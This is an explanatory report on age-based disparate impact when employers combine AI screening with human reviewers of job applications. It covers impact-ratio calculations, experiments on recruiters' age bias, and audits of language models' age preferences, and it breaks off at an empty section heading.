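# Combining human reviewers with AI screening to reduce age-based disparate impact in job interview selection

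## What are AI screening, human review and age-based disparate impact?

Employers often have far more job applicants than they can interview, and many now use software to narrow the pool. AI screening uses software to score, rank or filter applicants before anyone decides whom to interview. The software ranges from simple keyword rules to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A reviewer is a recruiter, manager or other person who judges applications, with or without seeing an AI score. A combined process is one in which both the software and the reviewers affect who gets an interview.

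Older applicants (people aged 40 or over, the group US federal law protects) can lose out to younger ones in AI screening or human review. Combining the two might let software and people catch each other's mistakes, since software applies the same rule to everyone and a person can spot a good applicant the rule missed. But it could also give older applicants two chances to be unfairly rejected. Few experiments have tested this directly for age. Much of the stronger evidence concerns gender or race, and those findings may not apply to age.

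### From application to interview

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on hiring software, reports that the average job posting attracts more than 100 candidates. It divides hiring into four stages: sourcing, where employers advertise and look for candidates; screening, where they cut the pool down to a manageable size; selection, which covers interviews and offers; and evaluation of the people they hired. Employers decide whom to interview at the end of screening.

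*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes what happens to a single application. The applicant sends in a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and then scores, ranks or filters it. An applicant with a high score may get an interview with the hiring manager, while one who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at the application.

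Some applicants are rejected even earlier. The ICO's *Key findings* from its talks with employers describe "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions that remove anyone who, for example, has no legal right to work in the UK or lacks a required qualification. These are about the simplest form of AI screening. Fabris and colleagues describe more elaborate forms, such as games that measure soft skills and recorded video interviews in which a model infers personality from facial expression, tone and sentence length.

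People influence AI screening both before applications arrive and after the tool has assessed them. Many tools produce a "fit" score, and the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that recruiters set the weights behind it, such as how much adaptability should count. Someone also has to choose the pass mark and the required qualifications. After the tool has run, reviewers pick who goes forward, usually from a dashboard of scores.

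Screening software may come from several companies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes systems in which one vendor supplies the program that extracts information from CVs and another supplies the ranking. An extraction program that shows no bias when tested alone can still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off.

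Fabris and colleagues point out that employers' records of how long people stayed in their jobs feed back into screening, as an outcome for the next model to predict. If managers pushed older employees out early, a model trained on those records could predict that older applicants will leave early.

### How common AI screening is

Estimates of AI use in recruitment vary widely. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) cites one estimate that 88% of organisations worldwide used some form of AI in recruitment as of 2019, and a 2024 survey in which one in four recruiters used AI in some capacity.

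*The State of AI in HR 2026* is more recent and more detailed. It reports a December 2025 survey by SHRM, a US-based professional body for human resources staff, of its research panel. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Large organisations were much more likely to use AI in human resources, with 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees doing so, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

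The 27% includes employers that use AI in recruiting only to write job postings or schedule interviews. SHRM reports that these are among the most common uses, along with screening and matching CVs. On the other hand, some respondents may run keyword filters that they don't think of as AI. The data are also unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. It seems fair to estimate that about a quarter of employers or fewer use AI for screening. The share of applications screened this way is probably higher, because the big employers that use AI most also tend to receive the most applications.

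In a 2025 survey by the UK's Institute of Student Employers, which the ICO cites, 70% of employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

### Five ways to combine software and people

The term "combined process" covers arrangements that have little in common. To see how they differ, suppose a firm's software scores applicants from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 60. It gives a score of 58 to a 57-year-old woman whose work history would impress a human reviewer.

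If the AI filters applicants first and people choose from those who remain, anyone who scores below 60 is rejected before a reviewer sees them. Reviewers can turn down an older applicant whom the software passed, but they cannot bring back one it rejected, however fair-minded they are.

A second arrangement keeps every application open and shows the AI score to the people who decide. A reviewer can then read her CV, disagree with her score of 58 and invite her anyway, which is called an override. Reviewers may not override the AI when they should, because people show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Employers told the ICO that their managers checked the scores and picked candidates by hand, and argued that this was meaningful human involvement. The ICO's evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions alone. The ICO's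 report on these talks, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on more than 30 employers who came forward voluntarily, so it can't show how widespread the problem is, though firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator are unlikely to be the most careless.

The software and the reviewer can also assess applicants independently, with the employer combining the results afterwards. How the employer combines them matters as much as keeping the assessments separate. Suppose the reviewer gives the woman 80. If the firm averages the two scores, she gets 69 and an interview. She also gets an interview if the firm requires a pass from either the software or the reviewer, but not if it requires a pass from both.

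In a fourth design, people re-examine the AI's rejections. The firm might reread all of them, a random sample, or only the near misses, which under most definitions would include a score of 58. It might also wait for applicants to complain. UK applicants have the right to ask for human review of a decision that no real person took part in, but this helps only those who know that software rejected them. The ICO's focus groups suggested that jobseekers don't always know how employers are using AI.

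The last option is to correct the data or the model behind the AI. Someone investigates why the model gave the woman 58, rather than rereading her application, and may find that it learned from past hires who were nearly all young and so marks down long careers. Mujtaba and Mahapatra list several possible sources of such a fault: the training data, the definition of a "good" hire that the model tries to predict, the choice of information it uses, and proxies, meaning details that indirectly reveal a protected attribute. A fairness toolkit, open-source software such as AI Fairness 360 or Fairlearn, can measure and reduce group differences in a model's output. Such a correction changes her score and that of every later applicant, but it requires access to the model. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that employers who buy their tools generally cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms.

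Nothing stops an employer from mixing these, for example by filtering first and then rereading the near misses.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute such as age. A manager who tells recruiters to skip anyone over 50 is doing this, and so is a reviewer who marks a CV down because its author seems old, even if the reviewer records a different reason.

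Disparate impact does not require such a motive. It arises when a neutral-looking practice selects one group at a markedly lower rate. Suppose that software ranks applicants by how recently they finished their education, to favour up-to-date skills. The rule applies to everyone and does not mention age, but it will still push most older applicants down the list. In guidance on selection software, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes disparate impact as a disproportionately large negative effect on a prohibited basis. The EEOC (2025) also calls it "adverse impact". That guidance concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which does not cover age. A separate statute covers age and has its own legal tests.

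The same hiring process can produce disparate impact through its screening software and disparate treatment through a reviewer at a later stage. The two require different evidence, because disparate treatment can happen to a single person, while disparate impact is visible only in figures for a whole group.

### Measuring the gap

Three quantities do most of the work. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage:

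selection rate = applicants in the group who pass ÷ applicants in the group who entered the stage

The impact ratio compares two groups by division, and the statistical parity difference compares them by subtraction:

impact ratio = older group's selection rate ÷ younger group's selection rate

statistical parity difference = younger group's selection rate − older group's selection rate

An impact ratio of 1 and a difference of 0 both mean that the groups pass at the same rate. *Employee Selection Procedures*, from the OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, instead divides the lower pass rate by the higher one, so its ratio can never exceed 1. When the older group's pass rate is always the numerator, a ratio above 1 means that older applicants passed more often.

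Take an invented stage in which software decides which of 280 applicants a manager will see.

| Group | Applicants | Pass | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 40 or over | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |

The impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75, and the statistical parity difference is 7.5 percentage points. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80, such as this stage's, as a sign of possible disparate impact.

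It only falls slightly short, though. If two more older applicants had passed, their rate would have been 25% and the ratio 0.83. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this big would still occur by luck about one time in five. With 2,800 applicants, the same percentages would be very unlikely to occur by luck. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the federal text that contains the rule (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths might not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above four-fifths might count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

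The ratio can also suggest a large disparity when the difference is small, or the reverse. If a very selective employer passes 4% of younger and 3% of older applicants, the ratio is again 0.75, but the difference is only one percentage point. If a lenient employer passes 90% and 82.5%, the difference is 7.5 points, as in the table, but the ratio is comfortably high at 0.92.

Each of these figures describes a single stage, and gaps multiply across successive stages, so a ratio means little unless its author states which stage it covers. Sharma and Molamohammadi complain that regulations are unclear about whether employers should apply the four-fifths rule at screening, at interview or at the final hire.

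Applying the rule to age means borrowing it, because the guidelines apply it to race, sex and ethnic group and expressly exclude duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines, which would not change the arithmetic. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

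### Why age is unlike other protected attributes

Employers' records sort people by race and sex into a handful of categories, but age is continuous, so any cutoff is a convention. With a cutoff at 40, applicants aged 39 and 41 fall into different groups even though they look much the same to a recruiter, while applicants aged 41 and 64 fall into the same one. The overall ratio can therefore hide large differences among older applicants. Suppose that 50 of the 80 older applicants in the table were aged 40 to 54 and that 15 of them passed, which is 30%, the same as the younger group's rate. The other 30 were 55 or over, and only 3 passed, which is 10%. The overall ratio of 0.75 would then be a weighted average of a ratio of 1 for the first set and 0.33 for the second.

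People also move from the younger group to the older one as they age. A man may apply at 38 and again at 42, so an employer has to record his age at each application. Reviewers either belong to the older group or expect to join it, whereas people don't usually expect to change race or gender. Whether this makes reviewers kinder to older applicants is an empirical question.

The hardest problem is that age correlates with experience and pay. An age proxy is information that reveals age without stating it, such as graduation year or length of career. Other attributes have proxies too. Mujtaba and Mahapatra describe an Amazon hiring tool that inferred gender from the colleges on applicants' CVs. An employer loses nothing by hiding that a college admits only women, because that has no bearing on whether its graduates can do a job. But employers treat prior experience as a basic predictor of suitability,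 so removing length of career from the data hides much of what an older applicant has to offer along with a strong hint about age. If employers keep it, a limit on years of experience or expected salary can shut out older applicants without mentioning age.

Finally, employers often have no record of applicants' ages. The Uniform Guidelines call for records by sex, race and ethnic group, but not age. The annual workforce reports that large US employers file cover race and sex, and the EEOC (2026) voted in July to propose ending those reports. An employer can therefore have all the data it needs to calculate an impact ratio for women, but only graduation years from which to estimate one for older applicants.

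## How do human reviewers treat older applicants?

In most experiments, reviewers prefer younger job applicants to equally qualified older ones. The strength of this preference depends on the job, the ages compared and what the CV reveals. An employer that adds human reviewers to AI screening also adds this preference, unless the process limits it.

### Invented applicants, real employers

Researchers usually measure hiring discrimination with correspondence experiments. They send fictitious CVs to employers with real vacancies, keeping the CVs as alike as possible except for the attribute under study. They then count callbacks, which are replies that invite the applicant to an interview or ask to talk further. The researchers choose the age on each CV, so if the younger versions consistently get more callbacks, the likely cause is how employers react to age.

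In 2019, David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button published a very large correspondence experiment. They answered more than 13,000 job postings with more than 40,000 applications, in sets of three that differed by age. Two of the three also co-wrote *Help Really Wanted?* (Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022), which reports that the 2019 experiment found robust evidence of discrimination against older women and strong but somewhat more varied evidence for older men. Other correspondence experiments on age generally also find discrimination against older applicants, including one published in 2019 by Magnus Carlsson and Stefan Eriksson, which used about 6,000 résumés with ages from 35 to 70.

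Human reviewers can strongly favor younger applicants, and the disadvantage for older ones can begin before 40. *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes* (Derous and Decoster, 2017) cites a Swedish experiment that compared 31-year-old applicants with equally qualified 46-year-olds. The younger applicants got over three times as many responses from employers hiring restaurant workers, and over four times as many from those hiring sales assistants. These differences correspond to impact ratios below 0.33 and 0.25. In an experiment in Madrid, 38-year-old applicants got significantly fewer callbacks than those aged 24 or 28. An employer that compared only applicants under and over 40 would miss part of that drop, because it would count the 38-year-olds as young.

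Correspondence experiments provide only limited evidence about human reviewers, because researchers see just the employer's reply and can't tell whether a manager or a keyword filter rejected the applicant. To isolate human judgement, researchers have to give CVs directly to recruiters.

### What recruiters read between the lines

Derous and Decoster asked 610 human resources professionals who recruited regularly to read a job description for a project manager and rate the suitability of four male applicants from 1 to 5. The researchers had tested the applicants' CVs beforehand to make sure the qualifications were equivalent. They left any count of years worked out of the CVs.

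The CVs hinted at age through names and hobbies. Two applicants had names that people in the region associate with older men, Frans and Fons, and two had young-sounding names, Jens and Niels. One man in each pair had hobbies such as snowboarding or crewing a lifeboat, while the other belonged to a bridge club or kept pigeons. Only half the recruiters saw dates of birth, which made the applicants with young-sounding names 26 and the others 54.

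| Applicant | Name | Hobbies | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jens | Young-sounding | Modern | 3.79 |
| Frans | Old-sounding | Modern | 3.54 |
| Fons | Old-sounding | Old-fashioned | 3.32 |
| Niels | Young-sounding | Old-fashioned | 3.21 |

Old-fashioned hobbies lowered an applicant's rating by 0.40 points, averaged over the two names, while an old-sounding name lowered it by only 0.07. The hobby effect may not be entirely about age, though. The lowest rating went to Niels, the apparently young man with the old-fashioned hobbies. Derous and Decoster suggest that he didn't fit recruiters' picture of a young applicant. Alternatively, recruiters may have been less impressed by pigeon-keeping than by lifeboat rescue, whatever the applicant's age.

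Hiding the date of birth did not help the older applicants. Recruiters who saw no dates gave lower ratings overall, and the gap between old-sounding and young-sounding names stayed about the same. Derous and Decoster think the missing date may have looked odd, since applicants in much of western Europe normally give one. In a country where CVs leave it out, hiding it would probably not lower ratings. But employers cannot rely on deleting the date alone, because the gap between names remained.

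Even a list of skills can act as an age proxy. Derous and Decoster describe research in which people associated rapid decision-making with younger people and understanding others' views with older people. Applicants who list understanding others' views as a skill may not realise that it suggests they are older, and employers cannot realistically remove skills from a CV.

In the same experiment, older recruiters gave slightly lower scores than younger recruiters to applicants with old-sounding names or old-fashioned hobbies. But in an earlier simulated hiring study, the bias against older candidates faded or even reversed when the evaluator was as old as the older candidate. Because the results are mixed, employers can't count on older reviewers to protect older applicants.

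### What happened when an employer hid age until the interview

Ratings of invented CVs don't show what happens to real applicants when reviewers can't see their age. *Age Discrimination in Hiring* (Neumark, 2024) compared two hiring procedures. In one, employers learned an applicant's age at the same time as everything else, and older applicants got job offers at a much lower rate than younger ones. In the other, employers chose whom to interview from detailed online applications that did not reveal age, then met those applicants in person.

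At the blind stage, older applicants were no less likely than younger ones to be selected for interviews. After the interviews, when their age was no longer hidden, they again received offers at a lower rate. The overall gap in offers was smaller than under the first procedure, and Neumark concludes that blinding part of the process may reduce discrimination.

The blind stage also helps to explain why older applicants fared badly when employers could see their age. If they had been weaker candidates on paper, reviewers should have passed them over at the blind stage too. The interview stage is harder to interpret because interviewers learn much more than an applicant's age, and some older applicants may have lost offers because of how they answered questions. Neumark reads the results of the two procedures together as consistent with age discrimination. The procedures could also have differed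 in ways other than hiding age, so the smaller gap doesn't prove what blinding would achieve elsewhere.

Older applicants can get interviews at the same rate as younger ones and still receive fewer offers. Suppose that 100 older and 100 younger people apply, and that blind selection gives 20 interviews to each group. The impact ratio for interviews is 1. If the employer then makes offers to 10 of the younger interviewees and 6 of the older ones, the ratio for the whole process is 0.6.

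Neumark's blind stage worked better for older applicants than hiding birth dates did in Derous and Decoster's study, most likely because it hid more. A CV without a birth date still contains many other hints of age, whereas an application form can be limited to relevant details. Removing only the obvious signs of age may achieve little. In another study that Derous and Decoster cite, participants were no more willing to hire "anonymous" candidates than openly older ones.

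### Choosing between a 32-year-old and a 60-year-old

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports an experiment that measures the age penalty more directly and tests one way for applicants to reduce it. The experiment recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US, through an online research platform. They included team leads and line managers as well as human resources specialists. Each saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer, and had to pick one person from each pair to interview.

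In some pairs, one candidate was about 32 and the other about 60. If recruiters had ignored age, they would have picked the older candidate half the time. When neither CV mentioned AI skills, they picked the older candidate in about 38% of pairs for software engineers, 35% for office assistants and 30% for graphic designers. Dividing each percentage by the younger candidate's share gives impact ratios of about 0.61, 0.54 and 0.43.

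These ratios are not comparable with ratios from a real vacancy or with the four-fifths rule. A recruiter who finds two candidates nearly equal but slightly prefers the younger one will pick the younger one every time, whereas a real employer could interview both. The choices were also hypothetical, so picking the wrong person had no consequences for the recruiters.

Stephany and colleagues then gave some of the older candidates AI skills, such as automating office work or using AI to find bugs in code. Some candidates only listed the skills, while others had a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university. The table shows how much each version multiplied an older candidate's odds of being picked, calculated from the paper's coefficients. Odds are the chance of being picked divided by the chance of not being picked.

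| Job | Skills listed only | LinkedIn certificate | Company certificate | University certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineer | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Office assistant | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Graphic designer | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

For office assistant jobs, a company or university certificate gave older candidates about an even chance against the younger candidate. The same certificates brought older software engineers close to an even chance, though the paper reports the range as 44% to 50% in its text and 50% to 55% in a figure caption. Certificates weren't essential for engineers, since simply listing the skills had the largest effect of all. Older graphic designers gained the least. Their odds were multiplied by 1.6, which raises a 30% chance to only about 41%. The smaller gain may be because many recruiters for design jobs were sceptical of AI in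 creative work.

The paper's experiment shows that a 60-year-old with an extra, fashionable skill, in this case AI, can do as well as a 32-year-old who lacks it. The paper concludes that AI skills "effectively" neutralise ageism for older candidates, but this goes further than the design allows, because the younger rival never had AI skills. Younger candidates also gained from AI skills when they competed with people their own age, so the gap would probably reopen if both candidates had them. The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the research, and Microsoft has an interest in people learning to use AI.

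### The problem of matching experience

All the experiments with invented CVs face the objection that they may not separate the effect of age from that of work experience. This problem hardly arises for gender or race, because a researcher can change a name from male to female and leave the rest of the CV alone. But a typical 60-year-old has worked for several decades longer than a typical 30-year-old, and there is no natural way to give them the same work history.

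If both CVs show five years of relevant work, the older applicant seems to have done little useful work for 30 years. An employer might reject that person for the thin record, and the rejection would count as age discrimination in the experiment. If the older CV shows a full career instead, the two applicants are no longer equally qualified. Some employers might favor the extra experience, which would hide their bias, while others might think the applicant is overqualified.

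Stephany and colleagues gave their younger office assistants three to five years of experience and their older ones a similar amount of relevant experience. Part of the penalty they measured could therefore be a reaction to the older applicants' unusual career histories. Derous and Decoster avoided this problem by leaving out years of experience, though a recruiter might wonder about the omission too.

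The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact size of any one gap, but it is much less convincing as an explanation for all of them. Neumark, Burn and Button designed their experiment to test for many sources of bias in earlier experiments on age, and they still found discrimination, most consistently against women. Neumark's comparison of hiring procedures involved no invented careers.

### Stereotypes behind the penalty

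Recruiters who prefer younger applicants may hold negative stereotypes about older ones. Derous and Decoster list common stereotypes, including that older people are less productive, less creative, less flexible and harder to train. Some recruiters also expect them to cost more and retire early. Older workers are also stereotyped as reliable and having a strong work ethic, but in these experiments the favourable stereotypes were not enough to close the gap.

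Economists distinguish two motives for discriminating against older applicants. In taste-based discrimination, an employer doesn't want older people around. In statistical discrimination, the employer has nothing against them but uses age to guess at something else, such as whether the applicant can lift heavy boxes. Such a guess may be right on average but wrong about a particular applicant. Derous and Decoster cite research that found age does not predict job performance in general, so using age to guess at performance isn't accurate even on average.

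Swedish employers strongly preferred applicants aged 31 to those aged 46, and the cost of training can't easily explain why. People who believe older workers are hard to train often add that an employer has fewer years to earn back the cost of training someone close to retirement. That might put an employer off a 60-year-old, but the 46-year-old applicants had roughly two decades of work ahead of them.

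Doubts about older applicants' adaptability often centre on technology. Stephany and colleagues suggest that recruiters assume older candidates' skills are out of date. If this assumption were the main cause of the age penalty, proof of current skills should help older candidates more than younger ones. Their results for software engineers are mixed. Listing AI skills multiplied an older candidate's odds by 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for a younger candidate competing with someone of the same age. A LinkedIn certificate helped the younger candidate more, multiplying the odds by about 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for the older one.

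A recruiter may accept that an older applicant can do the job but worry that they are overqualified, expecting someone with a long career to want more money, get bored or resent a younger boss. Experiments that shorten the older applicant's career remove the reason for this worry, so they can't measure how much it matters. It probably doesn't explain the penalty that Stephany and colleagues found, because their older candidates had no more relevant experience than the younger ones.

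Stereotypes can also affect who applies. Burn and colleagues posted fake job advertisements for administrative, retail and security roles and studied the real people who responded. Some advertisements contained phrases, based on real advertisements, that were close in meaning to stereotypes about older people's communication skills, physical ability or grasp of technology. The phrases did not have to mention age. Advertisements with one such phrase for each stereotype drew applicants who were 2.5 years younger on average, and the drop in applications began at around age 40.

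Burn and colleagues compared this with the 2019 correspondence experiment and estimate that such wording could reduce hiring of older workers nearly as much as direct discrimination does, though they caution that the estimate may not hold outside their experiments. An impact ratio can't detect this loss because it counts only people who applied.

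## How do AI screening tools treat older applicants?

AI screening can disadvantage older applicants even if nobody intends it to, because a model can copy past recruiters' preference for younger people. Tests of language models have given conflicting results about which age group they favour. In the most thorough test, where models chose between applicants, all ten favoured younger ones, though mostly less strongly than human recruiters do.

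### An age limit written into the software

The clearest example is iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company programmed its application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. One woman exposed the rule by applying twice, changing only her date of birth. The software rejected her when she gave her real date, but she got an interview offer when she gave a later one. In September 2023 the EEOC announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to settle the case. The company denied wrongdoing.

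This was disparate treatment because the rule named an age. The company could easily fix it by deleting the rule. A model that has learned from data to prefer younger applicants has no such rule to find.

### Learning from past decisions

Many screening models learn from an employer's records of whom it interviewed or hired. Suppose recruiters interviewed 30% of younger applicants and only 18% of equally qualified older ones, an impact ratio of 0.6. A model trained on those records to predict who gets an interview will score older applicants lower, because recruiters interviewed them less often. Testing the model against the same records won't reveal the problem, and a fairer model that ignored age would look less accurate.

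A pass mark can then make the gap much wider. If the model gives the typical younger applicant a 30% chance and an equally qualified older applicant an 18% chance, an employer that interviews everyone above 25% will interview only the younger one. The previous recruiters interviewed some of these older applicants, but the software would reject them all.

A model can also misjudge older applicants because its training data contain few of them. For example, if the data cover 950 younger applicants and 50 older ones, and the model judges 90% of the younger group correctly but only 60% of the older group, its overall accuracy is still 88.5%. An employer that checks only this figure will think the model works well. Some of the mistakes may favour older applicants, but most will probably go against them if the model gives high scores to CVs that resemble those of past successful staff and nearly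 all of those staff were young.

Tools that score recorded speech or video might transcribe older voices less accurately if they were trained mostly on young speakers, and then give the garbled answers lower scores. This is only a plausible guess, as there seems to be no published test of whether these tools score older applicants lower.

### Age proxies and experience caps

A model can use any age proxy that helps predict the outcome in its training data, including the date of a first job or the number of past employers. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* that even a first name can be a clue to age.

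A cap on years of experience can screen out older applicants. Suppose a recruiter sets the software to accept only people with three to eight years of experience, perhaps to avoid paying a senior salary. A 30-year-old who started work at 22 has eight years and passes, while a 50-year-old who started at the same age has 28 and fails. The result also depends on which jobs the software counts. Someone who changed career at 46 and has four years in the new field will pass if the software counts only relevant experience, but not if it counts every job.

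An employer can find a cap by checking the settings, but rejected applicants usually can't see those settings. Older workers are among those suing Workday, a large supplier of screening software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling that Workday must face their claims.

### Changing only the graduation year

Very few audits of language models change only an applicant's age and keep the rest of the application the same. The most thorough, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), gave ten models a job vacancy and two short applicant profiles and asked which person the employer should interview. Each profile listed a name, job title, degree, college, graduation year and a few skills. The researchers changed the graduation year in one profile to make the applicant seem either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58 years old, and also varied the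 name to signal race and sex.

The experiment covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, and each model made 121,600 choices. All ten models picked the older version less often than the younger one. The gap ranged from 1.2 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to 12.7 points for Zhipu's GLM 4, and averaged a little under 6 points.

These gaps are hard to compare with those for human recruiters, because the altered profile competed against someone of random age. If the older version had competed directly against the younger one, the gap would have been about twice as wide. A rough calculation suggests that the older applicant would then have won about 44% of the time on average and 37% with GLM 4, giving impact ratios of about 0.8 and 0.6. The human recruiters in Stephany and colleagues' experiment had ratios of 0.43 to 0.61. The most biased model was therefore about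 as biased as the least biased group of recruiters, and the other models were less biased. This comparison is loose because the jobs and ages differed between the two experiments.

Bone and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The base models favoured younger applicants by only about 2 points on average, and post-training widened the gap in eight of the ten. For one model, Olmo 3, the researchers could test versions saved during post-training. The gap grew from 5 points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and barely changed in the later steps.

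The same training also made the models better at choosing suitable applicants. Post-trained models gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills and job titles matched the vacancy, and these affected their choices much more than age, race and sex did. An employer who used a base model to avoid the age gap would therefore choose less suitable people.

Part of the measured gap may come from the models penalising slow career progress rather than age itself. The profiles gave a job title but no career history, so a "senior project engineer" who graduated 30 years ago may seem to have stalled, whereas one who graduated five years ago has risen quickly. Recruiters in experiments with invented CVs may react similarly to an older applicant's thin work record. Such a penalty would still hurt real older applicants, because many of them have stayed at the same level for years and are good at their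 jobs.

Even a small bias could matter more if many employers use similar models, because an applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly has less chance of a different result at the next. Bone and colleagues counted how often at least nine of the ten models would probably reject the same applicant. The rate was 20.1% for the older versions of the applicants and 14.5% for the younger ones. Across all applicants, it was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% after post-training. The models agreed mostly because they rated qualifications similarly, but their shared bias toward younger applicants made the result worse for older ones.

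### Opinions about age are a poor guide to choices

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, seem to have found that nine of ten language models leaned towards older workers, though the lean was mostly small. They asked the models, in 12 languages, how far they agreed that "organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers". They also tested the reverse statement.

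The table shows average answers for four of the models, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The lean is half the difference between the two answers, and positive numbers indicate a lean towards older workers.

| Model | Younger workers are better | Older workers are better | Lean towards older workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
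| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | +0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | +0.28 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Guey, Zhang and colleagues describe most of the models as weakly endorsing the statement in favour of older workers. But their overall scores are consistent only if these models disagreed with it, so the table shows their answers as disagreement. On this reading, only Llama 4 Maverick agreed that older workers were better. The others mostly rejected both generalisations, and more firmly the one favouring younger workers, but a model that does this can still pick the younger of two applicants.

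In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) gave ten models both the BiasLab statements and a short hiring test that made them choose between otherwise equal candidates of different ages. The same models leaned towards older workers on the statements but towards younger candidates in the hiring test. The hiring test had only 12 questions, so the direction of its result is more informative than the size.

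GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 never made a usable choice in that test, and the researchers quote the reply "I can't choose based on age". Refusing is sensible when age is the only difference, but it doesn't show that these models would ignore age when screening. In a real CV the graduation year is one detail among dozens, and the employer asks who the best candidate is, which wouldn't obviously cause a refusal.

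An employer also cannot rely on one test to find the least biased model. Guey, Bougault and colleagues found some agreement between tests on which models were most biased on age, but it disappeared when they excluded the tests that barely distinguished between models.

Alysia Blackham, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, posed as a technology employer seeking workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asked ChatGPT what age group to employ (Blackham, 2026, *Over 45 and looking for a job?*). ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 30 and also 30 to 45. When she repeated the test some months later, it suggested people in their "30s–50s".

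Blackham's question invited an answer about age, and two conversations can't show how often ChatGPT would give such advice. The job advertisement it drafted for her may be more relevant to ordinary employers. It included "fail fast", "fast-moving" and "a fresh perspective", which Blackham thinks would put off older workers. If such wording has the same effect as the stereotyped phrases in Burn and colleagues' advertisements, advertisements written by a language model could reduce the number of older applicants before screening begins.

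### Age and sex together

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that ChatGPT favoured older men. They had ChatGPT write résumés for people with male and female names and then score them from 1 to 100. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that they used 54 occupations and 32 names, which produced almost 17,300 résumés for each sex.

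Walsh reports for the University of California that when ChatGPT generated résumés, it made women 1.6 years younger than men on average and gave them less work experience. It then rated older men as more qualified. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, so ChatGPT was not reproducing a real pattern.

This is compatible with the finding that models prefer recent graduates. Older applicants in ChatGPT's résumés also had more experience, so an older man may have scored well because of his longer career, whereas Bone and colleagues changed the graduation year without adding experience. The *Nature* study is better evidence about how ChatGPT treats women than about how it treats a 60-year-old, because an average difference of 1.6 years is much smaller than the gap between a younger and an older applicant.

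Bone and colleagues found hardly any extra penalty for older women, although the strongest experiment on human employers suggests they might face a double disadvantage. In most models, age had about the same effect for women as for men, and in the rest the difference was only about 2 points. The profiles in their study stated when each person graduated, whereas ChatGPT had to invent ages for the *Nature* résumés. Removing dates from applications might therefore leave a model more room to guess that a woman is younger and less experienced than she is.

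### Newer models may have changed less on age

The direction of a model's bias can depend on its release date. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, using pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited applicants with typically White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured applicants with Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

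Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, so their results can't show whether age bias has changed. But Bone and colleagues measured race, sex and age, and found that post-training moved the models slightly towards Black and female applicants, and further away from older ones. The shifts for race and sex came largely from a few unusual models, while the shift against older applicants was much more consistent. This may be because developers have worked harder on race and gender than on age. An employer shouldn't take a good result for race or gender as a sign that a model is fair to older applicants.

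### Order and chance

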